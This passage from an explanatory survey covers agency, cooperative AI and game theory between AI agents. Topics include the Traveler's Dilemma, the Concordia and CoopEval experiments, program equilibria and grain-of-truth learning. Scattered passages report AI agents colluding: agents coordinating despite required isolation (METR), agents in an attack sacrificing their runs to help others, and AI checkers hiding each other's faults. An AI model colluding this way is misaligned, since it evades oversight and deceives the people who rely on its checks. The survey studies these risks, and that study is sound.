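Describing a thermostat as preferring 20°C to any other temperature predicts what it does. On Hallgren's view, agency is a modelling choice, so the only question is whether this description is more useful than a description of the switch. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The world-model theorems do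 not show that a thermostat has a world model, because it responds only to the present temperature and pursues no multi-step goal.

A chess program that searches ahead has a score for each position and an exact model of the rules in its code. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover it, because the program accepts only one goal and the game can't get from every position to every other, since captured pieces never return. The theorem's conditions guarantee that a system has a model, but a system can have one without meeting them. The causal test depends on how the program works inside. If a programmer edits the rules so that bishops move like knights, the search will find new plans. A neural network trained to pick moves without searching might play identical chess under the old rules, so a definition based only on moves couldn't distinguish the two programs. But after the edit,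 the network would carry on as before. Kenton and colleagues would say that such a network is generally not an agent by itself, but that the process that trained it is.

The language model is the hardest case. Its weights are as fixed as those of the chess network, which fails the causal test for that reason, but its behaviour also depends on the text it is given. If it is told that the "delete" command now only archives files, it may well choose another command to free up space, and it can also change course when an error message shows that a tool doesn't work as expected. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and the same reasoning applies to the model wherever it adapts reliably. A model that takes instructions is also closer than the other two systems to the goal-following agents in the world-model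 theorems, although it works in an open-ended world that it sees only in part. Its preferences fit the theory least well. Richens and colleagues point out that current systems don't satisfy the usual axioms of rationality, which is why their theorem assumes competence instead. A language model can therefore pass the causal test and encode a great deal about its surroundings without having a single consistent utility function.

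## What cooperative AI studies

A language model with tools usually works for somebody, and many of the agents it meets will work for somebody else. Even if they all reason perfectly, they can produce an outcome that none of their users wanted, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a field to deal with such problems. It defined the field as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition covers both AI systems that cooperate themselves and tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as translation software.

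Agents can improve their joint welfare unless they are in pure conflict, as in chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Yet many of the best-known multi-agent systems play games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In a rough count that sorted cited papers by keyword, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10–15% of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning papers dealt with pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. They wanted more research on common interests and on mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

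### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues list four things that agents need in order to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Their main example is traffic with self-driving cars.

Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A self-driving car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication includes sharing information, as when a car warns those behind it about debris on the road, even if another company made them. Communication is harder when the agents have a reason to deceive each other.

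Commitment means making a promise that others can rely on. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B would let it in, but only if A keeps moving across instead of staying in B's lane. If A can't make a believable promise to do that, B won't let it in. Understanding and communication aren't enough here, just as merely promising to cooperate wouldn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma.

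Institutions are the rules and structures that shape the behaviour of a whole population. They can be informal, like the custom of letting cars merge in turn, or formal, like a congestion charge. Designing them means taking the view of a planner who cares about everyone on the road, whereas the other three capabilities mostly belong to individual agents.

The same capabilities can also do harm, since an agent that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that funds much of the field, gives an example in which one agent uses its understanding of another to its own advantage. Two friends each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they go to different concerts, both get 0. If they go together, the one who prefers that composer gets 2 and the other gets 1. Suppose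 the Bach lover learns by trial and error, and the Stravinsky lover knows this. If she always chooses Stravinsky, he never gets anything for choosing Bach, so he learns to choose Stravinsky too. This is called opponent shaping. Here it leads to an outcome that is good for both friends, but always the one she prefers.

### Two neighbouring fields

Despite its name, cooperative AI makes little use of cooperative game theory. That theory studies which coalitions form and what they do, assuming that something enforces their agreements. With enforcement, the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree to cooperate. Researchers in cooperative AI often have to find out how agents could reach and keep an agreement at all. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) therefore mostly uses noncooperative game theory, in which each player chooses separately and the Nash equilibrium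 is the central concept.

The field also differs from alignment, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem because the user's preferences take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which the preferences of several principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) all count. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given and studies what they can achieve together. Even if alignment succeeds completely, so that each machine shares all its user's interests, two users can still have plenty to bargain over.

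### The Traveler's Dilemma

Conitzer and Oesterheld use a game called the Traveler's Dilemma to argue that aligning each agent separately isn't enough. Two AI agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about this lower number. The agents care about it too, but each also has a slight preference for being the one with the lower quality:

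utility = lower of the two qualities + bonus

The agent that chooses the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, and the other gets no bonus. If they choose the same quality, each gets a bonus of 2. The table shows what happens when both agents choose the same quality and one then lowers its choice by 1.

| Both choose | Each gets | An agent that goes 1 lower gets | The other then gets |
|---|---|---|---|
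| 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | not possible | – |

If both agents choose the same quality above 0, either can gain 1 by going slightly lower, so those choices are not an equilibrium. Unequal choices are not an equilibrium either, because the agent with the higher quality could gain 2 by matching the other. The only equilibrium pair is therefore 0 and 0, which is the worst possible result for the people who rely on the service. Each agent gets 2, although both could have had 9.

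Conitzer and Oesterheld call these agents "almost perfectly aligned", which is generous, because a bonus of 4 is more than half the range of qualities. But the argument holds for larger ranges too. An agent that goes one level lower loses 1 and gains 2 in bonus, whether the scale ends at 7 or at 1,000. On the longer scale the bonus is only 0.4% of the range, and the only equilibrium still has both agents at 0. If the bonus were 1 instead of 4, an agent going lower would lose 1 and gain only 0.5, so two agents at 7 would stay there. The danger therefore depends less on how much the agents' goals differ overall than on whether an agent gains more than it loses from a small change.

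Without any bonus, choosing 7 would never be worse than choosing anything else, and the problem would disappear. The example therefore doesn't show that agents with exactly the same goal would fail. Conitzer and Oesterheld's other description of the game makes a stronger case for a separate field. In it, each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people, and the groups' interests conflict slightly. Better alignment wouldn't remove the bonus, because it would be part of what each group wants.

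The prediction also assumes that the agents choose once, without a binding agreement, and that each expects the other to follow the reasoning all the way to 0. An agent that expects the other to choose 7 will choose 6. If both do this, each gets 8. If both think one step further and choose 5, each gets 7. Better reasoning can therefore make both agents worse off. Agents can also reach 0 without such reasoning. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own utility would end up there.

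One could train every agent to choose 7 regardless, but such an agent would get 6 against a rival that chose 6, while the rival would get 10. Similarly, the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests in its course that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The Traveler's Dilemma illustrates one of many ways groups of AI systems can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides these failures into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two cars swerve to the same side while trying to avoid a collision. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ, as in the second version of the Traveler's Dilemma.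 In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to. For example, pricing algorithms at rival firms might keep prices high together. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had coordinated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples in the table combine theirs with simple illustrations.

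| Risk factor | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide or misstate them. | A buyer and a seller both bluff, and a deal that would have suited both falls through. |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection affects the whole group. | One agent's error spreads to every agent that relies on it. |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour. | Users switch to the agent that undercuts its partners. |
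| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to each other and set off feedback loops. | Trading programs respond to each other's sales by selling more. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or bind themselves to threats or mistakes. | Car B doesn't let car A into its lane. |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. | Several agents each do a harmless part of a dangerous task. |
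| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack. | Many agents attack one target together. |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of destabilising dynamics. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% in a very short time, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that high-frequency traders, who use algorithms, played a major role. The traders' programs were far simpler than today's language models.

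Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, including the alignment problem. They don't claim that their seven factors are complete or that they never overlap. The list also doesn't include how likely each failure is. They think finding this out will require new tests, because developers mostly test their systems one at a time.

### The Concordia contest

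One such test was a contest that the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Concordia is a program that simulates social situations in text. Each agent describes its intended action in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens.

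The contest had five settings. In one, workers decide whether to strike. If enough of them do, wages rise for everyone, but only the strikers lose a day's pay. In another, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. The other three involve haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub with friends, and playing games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show.

Every agent ran on the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so no team could win by using a better one. The teams wrote the surrounding code, which handled tasks such as memory and calculations. They practised on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. In some runs, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, the submitted agent joined a group with established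 habits and had to work out what they were and adapt.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, set by the lowest and highest possible scores in each scenario, the average was 0.426. The agents averaged nearly 0.9 in one scenario but did much worse in most. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it needed. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent.

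The final round, between the five best submissions and the baseline, showed how much success depends on the partners. The agent rated highest in the first round came last of the six, and the winner had previously been fourth.

Smith and colleagues are cautious about what the low scores mean. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios. The model also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Since every agent used the same small model, the contest was a fair comparison of the teams' code but weak evidence about the larger models that companies now use as agents.

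### Changing the rules of the game

A more recent study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested stronger models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. It used six language models, counting Google's Gemini 3 Flash twice, with and without reasoning. The models played the games against each other and against copies of themselves, then played them again under changed rules that should make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player.

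The quality game from the earlier example shows how the changes work:

- Repetition: The agents play again and again with the same partner. Both choose 7, but if either ever goes lower, both choose 0 from then on. An agent that goes lower gets 10 once and then 2 per round, while an agent that doesn't gets 9 per round. If the chance of another round is always 80%, as in most of the experiments, that makes an average total of 18 against 45. Any chance above 1/8 would be enough.
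- Reputation: The agents change partners every round but can see how each new partner has behaved before.
- Mediation: Each agent may let a mediator choose for it. The mediator chooses 7 for both if both agree to this, and 0 for an agent that agrees alone. Refusing then yields at most 2, and agreeing yields 9.
- Contract: The agents agree that whoever chooses the lower quality will pay the other 3. Going from 7 to 6 now yields 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 9. If both are at 0, an agent that goes up to 1 gets 3 instead of 2, so the agents have a reason to climb.

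In the experiments, the models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. The version of the Traveler's Dilemma used prices from $2 to $5. If both players named $2, each got $2, and if both named $5, each got $5. The last column shows how far the rules moved average payoffs across all four games from the level where everyone defects (0%) to the level where everyone cooperates (100%).

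| Rules | Average payoff in the Traveler's Dilemma | Same, after the better-scoring models spread | Gain from cooperation across all four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | $2.19 | $2.00 | 7% |
| reputation, with partners' own past partners also shown | $2.07 | – | 23% |
| reputation, simpler version | $2.12 | – | 32% |
| repetition | $3.08 | $5.00 | 59% |
| mediation | $4.00 | $5.00 | 70% |
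| contract | $4.13 | $5.00 | 80% |

Under the original rules, the newer models almost always defected, much as the theory predicts. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned the least. The second column of payoffs comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best. This competition removed the little cooperation seen under the original rules, but it led to full cooperation when the games included repetition, mediation or contracts.

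Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four changes allow an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past behaviour are detailed enough. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't determine which of the two the players will reach, so it took experiments to find the large differences in the table. Reputation did badly partly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record.

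The instructions told each model to maximise its own points, so these results show how models play when asked to be selfish, not how they behave by default. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) suggests that their default behaviour can be quite different, at least in a game where players contribute money to a common fund and risk a collective loss if they miss a target. Most models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and contributing was pointless. The paper warns that a prompt which states the target and the number of rounds may suggest dividing one by the other. A model that does this will look cooperative without responding to the incentives or to the other players. The two experiments use different games and instructions, so they don't contradict each other. Together they show that counting cooperative choices is a poor measure unless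 one also changes the incentives and checks whether the choices change.

### What counts as cooperative AI in 2026

The Cooperative AI Foundation's latest call for research proposals is narrower than the 2020 definition. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out the alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight of individual agents, which fits the original distinction between vertical and horizontal problems. It also rules out solutions in which one overseer controls all the agents. The easiest answer to the Traveler's Dilemma, a single owner who orders both agents to choose 7, is therefore out of scope. Training an agent to be more cooperative is also out of scope if the researchers test it only alone or in pairs.

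The foundation also excludes tools that mainly help people cooperate with each other, although Dafoe and colleagues had included them in the field. It won't fund work that mainly makes agents more capable, even at cooperation, unless the work has a clear safety purpose. This restriction is consistent with the worry that agents can also use cooperative skills to make threats and collude.

Two more exclusions concern method. The first is purely conceptual, philosophical or policy work with no technical element or plausible route to a technical application. The second is "toy systems", such as repeated matrix games and simple auctions, unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to populations of language-model agents that use tools and have lasting memories in realistic settings. A study of the Traveler's Dilemma alone would not qualify, and a proposal for another experiment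 like *CoopEval* would have to explain how results from small games carry over to these agents.

These rules favour experiments on large groups of realistic agents over the study of ideal ones. Most of the theory in the earlier sections would not qualify, either because it concerns a single agent or because there is no clear way to apply it to current systems. But the rules apply to one call for proposals, and the foundation says it excludes some topics because others are pursuing them elsewhere. The rules are therefore better evidence of what the foundation thinks is neglected than of what everyone in the field works on.

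The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *The Science of Agent Networks*, also includes theory. The foundation asks for formal definitions of collective agency, which would specify when a group of AI systems has goals or abilities of its own. This is the question of what makes a system an agent, applied to a group. The foundation wants definitions that researchers can apply in realistic settings, and it objects that several existing ones require more observations and interventions than is feasible. The causal test for single agents has a similar weakness.

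## Problems the two fields share, and where the line between them runs

Several problems interest researchers in both fields, including collective agency. Agents can also meet copies of themselves, read each other's code before acting, or learn about each other as they interact. In these cases, how well the agents do together depends on how each one reasons, so the cases are a good test of any proposed line between agent foundations and cooperative AI.

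### Cooperation between copies

Software is easy to copy, so an AI agent may well have to deal with a copy of itself, such as when a buyer and a seller use the same assistant to negotiate. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a game, based on one by Douglas Hofstadter, to show how similar agents might cooperate without communicating. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each replies with C or D without communicating with the others. Sending C gives every other participant $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Everyone cares only about their own money, and the letter says that Hofstadter picked all of them for their skill at reasoning about strange situations.

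If everyone sends C, each participant gets 19 × 2 = $38. If everyone sends D, each gets $5. Let p be the probability that any other participant sends C if you do, and r the probability that they send C if you send D. The expected payoffs under EDT, which treats your choice as evidence, are

EU(C) = 38 × p

EU(D) = 38 × r + 5

An EDT agent therefore sends C if p exceeds r by more than 5/38 (about 13 percentage points). For example, if p is 60% and r is 40%, C is worth $22.80 and D is worth $20.20. A CDT agent uses the same probability for both choices, because its letter can't affect anyone else's, so D is always worth $5 more. An FDT agent looks for participants who run the same decision procedure as it does. Three are enough for it to send C, because if the procedure returns C, their letters bring the agent $6, which is more than the $5 it gives up by not sending D.

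The larger the group, the less similar its members need to be. With 200 participants, an EDT agent would need a difference of only 1.3 percentage points, compared with more than 33 in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section.

The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about another's. Clifton suggests three possible sources of such evidence. Two agents may have made the same decisions in similar problems before. An agent's choice may be evidence about how many agents act that way in such situations. Or the agents may have similar code, though nobody has a rigorous definition of "similar" here. Identical programs with identical inputs will do the same thing, but two copies of an assistant with different instructions from different users may not.

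Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the philosophical literature offers little guidance on how to build a learning agent that cooperates with its copy. They cite work showing that one common reinforcement-learning method tends to produce CDT-like behaviour, while other ways of learning lead to more EDT-like behaviour. The experiment in which training against copies moved Kimi towards CDT also suggests that the learning method matters.

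There is some evidence that AI agents cooperate in surprising ways outside the laboratory. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, reports on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 describe OpenAI agents that ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The paper treats this as a puzzle for game theory, because the sacrifice appeared irrational for each agent individually. The agents may simply have cared about a shared goal, so their behavior doesn't show that they reasoned as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends.

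### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning up the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar and places no value on cleaning up the other town's. The table gives the value of each outcome in thousands of units, with Fund 1's value first.

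| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans its town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 cleans its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A fund always gains 10,000 units by cleaning the streets, yet both funds would prefer that they both gave to climate. Suppose that AI systems run the funds and that each can read the other's code. If each system tries to predict the other's choice by running its code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Even if a system could predict the other's choice, its best response would still be to clean the streets.

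Moshe Tennenholtz and others avoided this problem by analysing the choice of program instead of the program's own reasoning. Two people, Alice and Bob, each submit a program, which receives the other program's code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither Alice nor Bob would gain by submitting a different program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests that the programs could also be prompts that people write for language models.

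The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, Alice and Bob each get 3 if they both submit this program. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because an extra blank line in one program makes both defect. Two real funds would probably have different code, if only because they support different towns.

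Mihaly Barasz and co-authors proposed a less fragile program in 2014. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Löb's theorem ensures that two copies of the program cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Andrew Critch adapted the idea in 2019 to proofs of limited length.

1. If S has a short enough proof, the program finds it and cooperates, so S is true.
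2. The proof system can verify the first step, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system then also proves S itself.
4. The program finds this proof and cooperates.

Critch's version of the theorem shows that this works if the program can search through long enough proofs. Nobody can exploit the program, because it cooperates only when its opponent will too, so Alice can't get more than 3 by submitting a different program against it. It also cooperates with many programs whose code differs from its own.

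Small changes to such programs can have unexpected effects. Suppose a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program sounds more trusting, but the argument above still works with the two actions swapped, so two copies of it defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe similar surprises and list ten open problems. They argue that current game theory is poorly equipped for this setting, since researchers often can't predict the outcome of even a single game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* works out what happens when a program that needs a proof of cooperation before it cooperates meets one that needs a proof of defection before it defects. The paper's proofs have been checked with the software Lean.

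In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. With a probability of 1%, it simply cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain has a 1% chance of ending at every step, so it lasts 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier one copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

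To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob submits Oesterheld's program and Alice submits one that cooperates with it with probability q. Bob's program then cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99q. Alice gets 3 points whenever Bob's program cooperates, plus 1 point whenever hers defects, so her average payoff is

3 × (0.01 + 0.99q) + (1 − q) = 1.03 + 1.97q

If Alice's program always defects, she gets 1.03. If it always cooperates, she gets 3, which is the best she can do.

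| Opponent | Program that requires an exact copy | Program that requires a proof | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| an exact copy | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| a copy with an extra blank line | defects | cooperates, given a long enough search | cooperates |
| a program that always cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| a program that always defects | defects | defects | cooperates 1% of the time |

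Oesterheld also proved a correspondence between games played by programs of this kind and repeated games. Roughly, the chance of another simulation corresponds to the chance of another round. With three players, though, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If a program simulates both of the others 99% of the time, each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, which leads to an average of more than 900 simulations at the tenth level.

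Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to end up in that equilibrium. More generally, program equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could guarantee itself. If Alice's program accepts only one of these outcomes and Bob's accepts only another, they may end up with none of them.

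### What the agent itself should think

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that program equilibrium "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". Alice and Bob have to be rational, but their programs just carry out instructions. This may suit engineers, who are in Alice and Bob's position. But Conitzer and Oesterheld would also like a learning system to discover for itself that it could use a program like Oesterheld's.

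They use another game to show how the agent's view can differ from its designer's. Player 1 can send $10 to player 2, and the money triples on the way. Player 2 can then return as much of the $30 as it likes. A selfish player 2 would keep it all, so player 1 sends nothing. Now suppose player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding. From the designer's point of view, player 2 should return, say, $15, because a program that does so ends up with $15, while one that would keep everything gets nothing.

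The program itself is in a harder position, because when it sees $30 arrive, it can't tell whether this is the simulation or the real game. It would do better to return $15 in the simulation but keep the money in the real game. Its choice therefore seems to depend on how likely it is to be in a simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that player 1 runs one simulation and a 50% chance that it runs none. Some philosophers say that player 2, on seeing the money, should still give a probability of 1/2 to there being no simulation. Others say 1/3, because player 2 faces the decision twice if there is a simulation and only once if there isn't. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that, as a first approximation, EDT agents choose well if they use 1/2 and CDT agents if they use 1/3. They want a theory in which the agent's view and the designer's are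 consistent.

An agent that reads another's code also has logical uncertainty about what that code will do. Clifton therefore argues that a good theory of games between programs needs a good theory of decisions under logical uncertainty, which logical induction alone doesn't provide.

### Learners that predict each other

Agents that can't read each other's code can still learn from each other's behaviour. A Bayesian player can assign a probability to each strategy the other player might be using, and update those probabilities as the game goes on. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if every player gives some probability to the others' actual strategies and responds as well as possible to its beliefs.

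The grain of truth is the condition that each player considers the others' actual strategies possible, and it is hard to satisfy. Suppose two players each start with a list of simple strategies the other might use. The first player's best response has to allow for everything on its list, so it may be too complicated to appear on the second player's list. We could add it, but that would change the second player's beliefs, and its new best response may be missing from the first player's list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that we could go on adding strategies like this forever. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that already includes the best responses to beliefs about that set.

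Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using a list of strategies that each cooperate forever or cooperate up to some round and then defect from then on. All of them also switch to permanent defection as soon as anyone defects. If you are sure that your opponent will cooperate up to round 10, your best response is to cooperate up to round 9 and defect in round 10, where you get 4 instead of 3. That strategy is also on the list. The same holds whatever you believe about which strategy on the list your opponent is using, so the list contains a grain of truth. But the example covers only one known game and very simple behaviour.

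A list of every computable strategy doesn't contain a grain of truth, for a reason similar to the one behind the bridge keeper. A player that weighs all these strategies can't be computable itself, so it isn't on its own list. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution that uses a reflective oracle, the imaginary device behind Reflective AIXI, a variant of the ideal learner AIXI. Programs can query the oracle to check whether a program's probability of producing a certain output is above some number, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above the number and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may return either answer at random.

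Matching pennies shows how this helps. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. Each player asks the device whether the other is more likely than not to show heads, then picks the best response. If the device always answered yes to the first player, the first would show heads, the second would respond with tails, and the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the first would show tails, the second would respond with heads, and the answer would again be wrong. The only consistent possibility is that each player shows heads exactly half the time and the device answers both at random. This is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the players reach it without being told to randomise.

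The device makes it possible to construct a set that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. As Leike explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian agent then has a grain of truth even if its environment contains equally powerful Bayesian agents. No computer can implement the device exactly, but one version is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that approach the right answers, although nobody can tell how close the latest one is.

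A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know which game they are in. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, a Bayesian player may never try the action that would show its beliefs are wrong. The 2016 paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Over time, the agent acts on every hypothesis it considers plausible.

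*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, acknowledges that the earlier paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper provides one for Bayesian players in known repeated games. For unknown games, it proves that there are limit-computable strategies that work in every computable multiplayer game. With these strategies, the probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time.

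This is a strong result about prediction and individual success, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two players that defect in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma are each responding to the other as well as they can, which satisfies the theorem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, mostly by researchers at Google, considers learners that might do better. An ordinary Bayesian agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions. An embedded Bayesian agent also predicts its own actions, using a single model of a universe that includes the agent itself. Its choices can then be evidence about what other agents will do, much as in Hofstadter's game. For example, if two AI systems come from the same base model, each may learn that they tend to act alike, which gives each a reason to cooperate that an ordinary learner would miss.

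The paper argues that this follows from a preference for simple hypotheses. If one agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated programs of that length take about 200 bits, but two copies of the same program take only slightly more than 100. A Solomonoff prior therefore gives more weight to universes with similar agents, and the paper proves that under this prior an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. That information may not be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. With the payoffs used here, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma has to make the other player's cooperation more than 33 percentage points more likely.

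These learners also need a grain of truth. The paper constructs a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to reflective oracles, which can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Given a grain of truth, embedded Bayesian agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts as well as possible given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. These beliefs could still be wrong about untried actions. For example, an agent that always cooperates with its twin may never find out whether the twin would have cooperated even if the agent had defected. The paper proves that the agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities, but only under additional conditions.

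### Three possible lines

One could separate the two fields by the number of agents, by whether the theory takes the point of view of an agent or its designer, or by the standard of success. The table applies these tests to the shared problems and to one clear example from each field.

| Problem | Agents | Standpoint | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy's choice of $5 or $10 | one | the agent's | the agent's own payoff |
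| Hofstadter's letter | 20 | the agent's | the agent's own payoff |
| grain of truth | two or more | the agent's | each agent's own payoff |
| programs that read code | two or more | the designer's | each designer's payoff, and the joint outcome |
| a contract in the quality game | two | the designer's | the quality that people receive |

Researchers in agent foundations include some problems with several agents in their subject, which is hard to reconcile with dividing the two fields by the number of agents. Under that division, every problem except Emmy's would belong to cooperative AI. Demski and Garrabrant list coordination, extortion and reasoning about other agents among the problems of decision theory for embedded agents. They explain that an agent smaller than its world may share that world with copies of itself. If two robots of Emmy's model run the same code and have had the same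 experiences, it isn't obvious whether one of them should choose as if it controlled both.

The count also depends on how one describes the situation. Work on the grain of truth often treats a player's opponents as part of its environment, which turns a game with many players into a problem for one agent. The agent that presses a button twice and forgets the first press has a coordination problem even though it is alone. Critch's count is useful for sorting typical examples, but it doesn't settle cases like these.

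The difference in standpoint can't be what separates the two fields, because it runs through both, although it looks more promising, especially after Conitzer and Oesterheld's remark about program equilibrium. Drawing the line there would assign cooperative AI the question of which program Alice and Bob should submit, and agent foundations the question of how the program itself should think, but researchers in both fields work on both questions. Three of the people behind the proof-based program, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also worked on MIRI's theory of trust in successors. In agent foundations, the case for FDT depends largely on how well a policy does on average, which is a designer's concern. In cooperative AI, Conitzer and Oesterheld want to know how an agent should reason when it might be in a simulation.

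Dividing the fields by their standard of success fits the cases best. On this division, agent foundations studies whether an agent believes and chooses well given its own goals, and cooperative AI studies whether the result is good for the parties together. Wyeth and his co-authors prove that each learner does nearly as well as it can against the others. Their theorem belongs to agent foundations, even with a hundred players, because it would still hold if all the players did badly together. A contract that makes the agents in the quality game choose 7 belongs to cooperative AI, because its purpose is to improve their joint outcome.

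One result can meet both standards. Oesterheld's program is interesting because submitting it is individually rational for Alice and Bob, and because each gets 3 instead of 1. Judging a result by its outcome also requires specifying whose outcome counts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* is partly about AI systems assigned to check each other's work. If these systems cooperate by hiding each other's faults, they benefit, but the people who rely on the checks are worse off. The paper models this collusion as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

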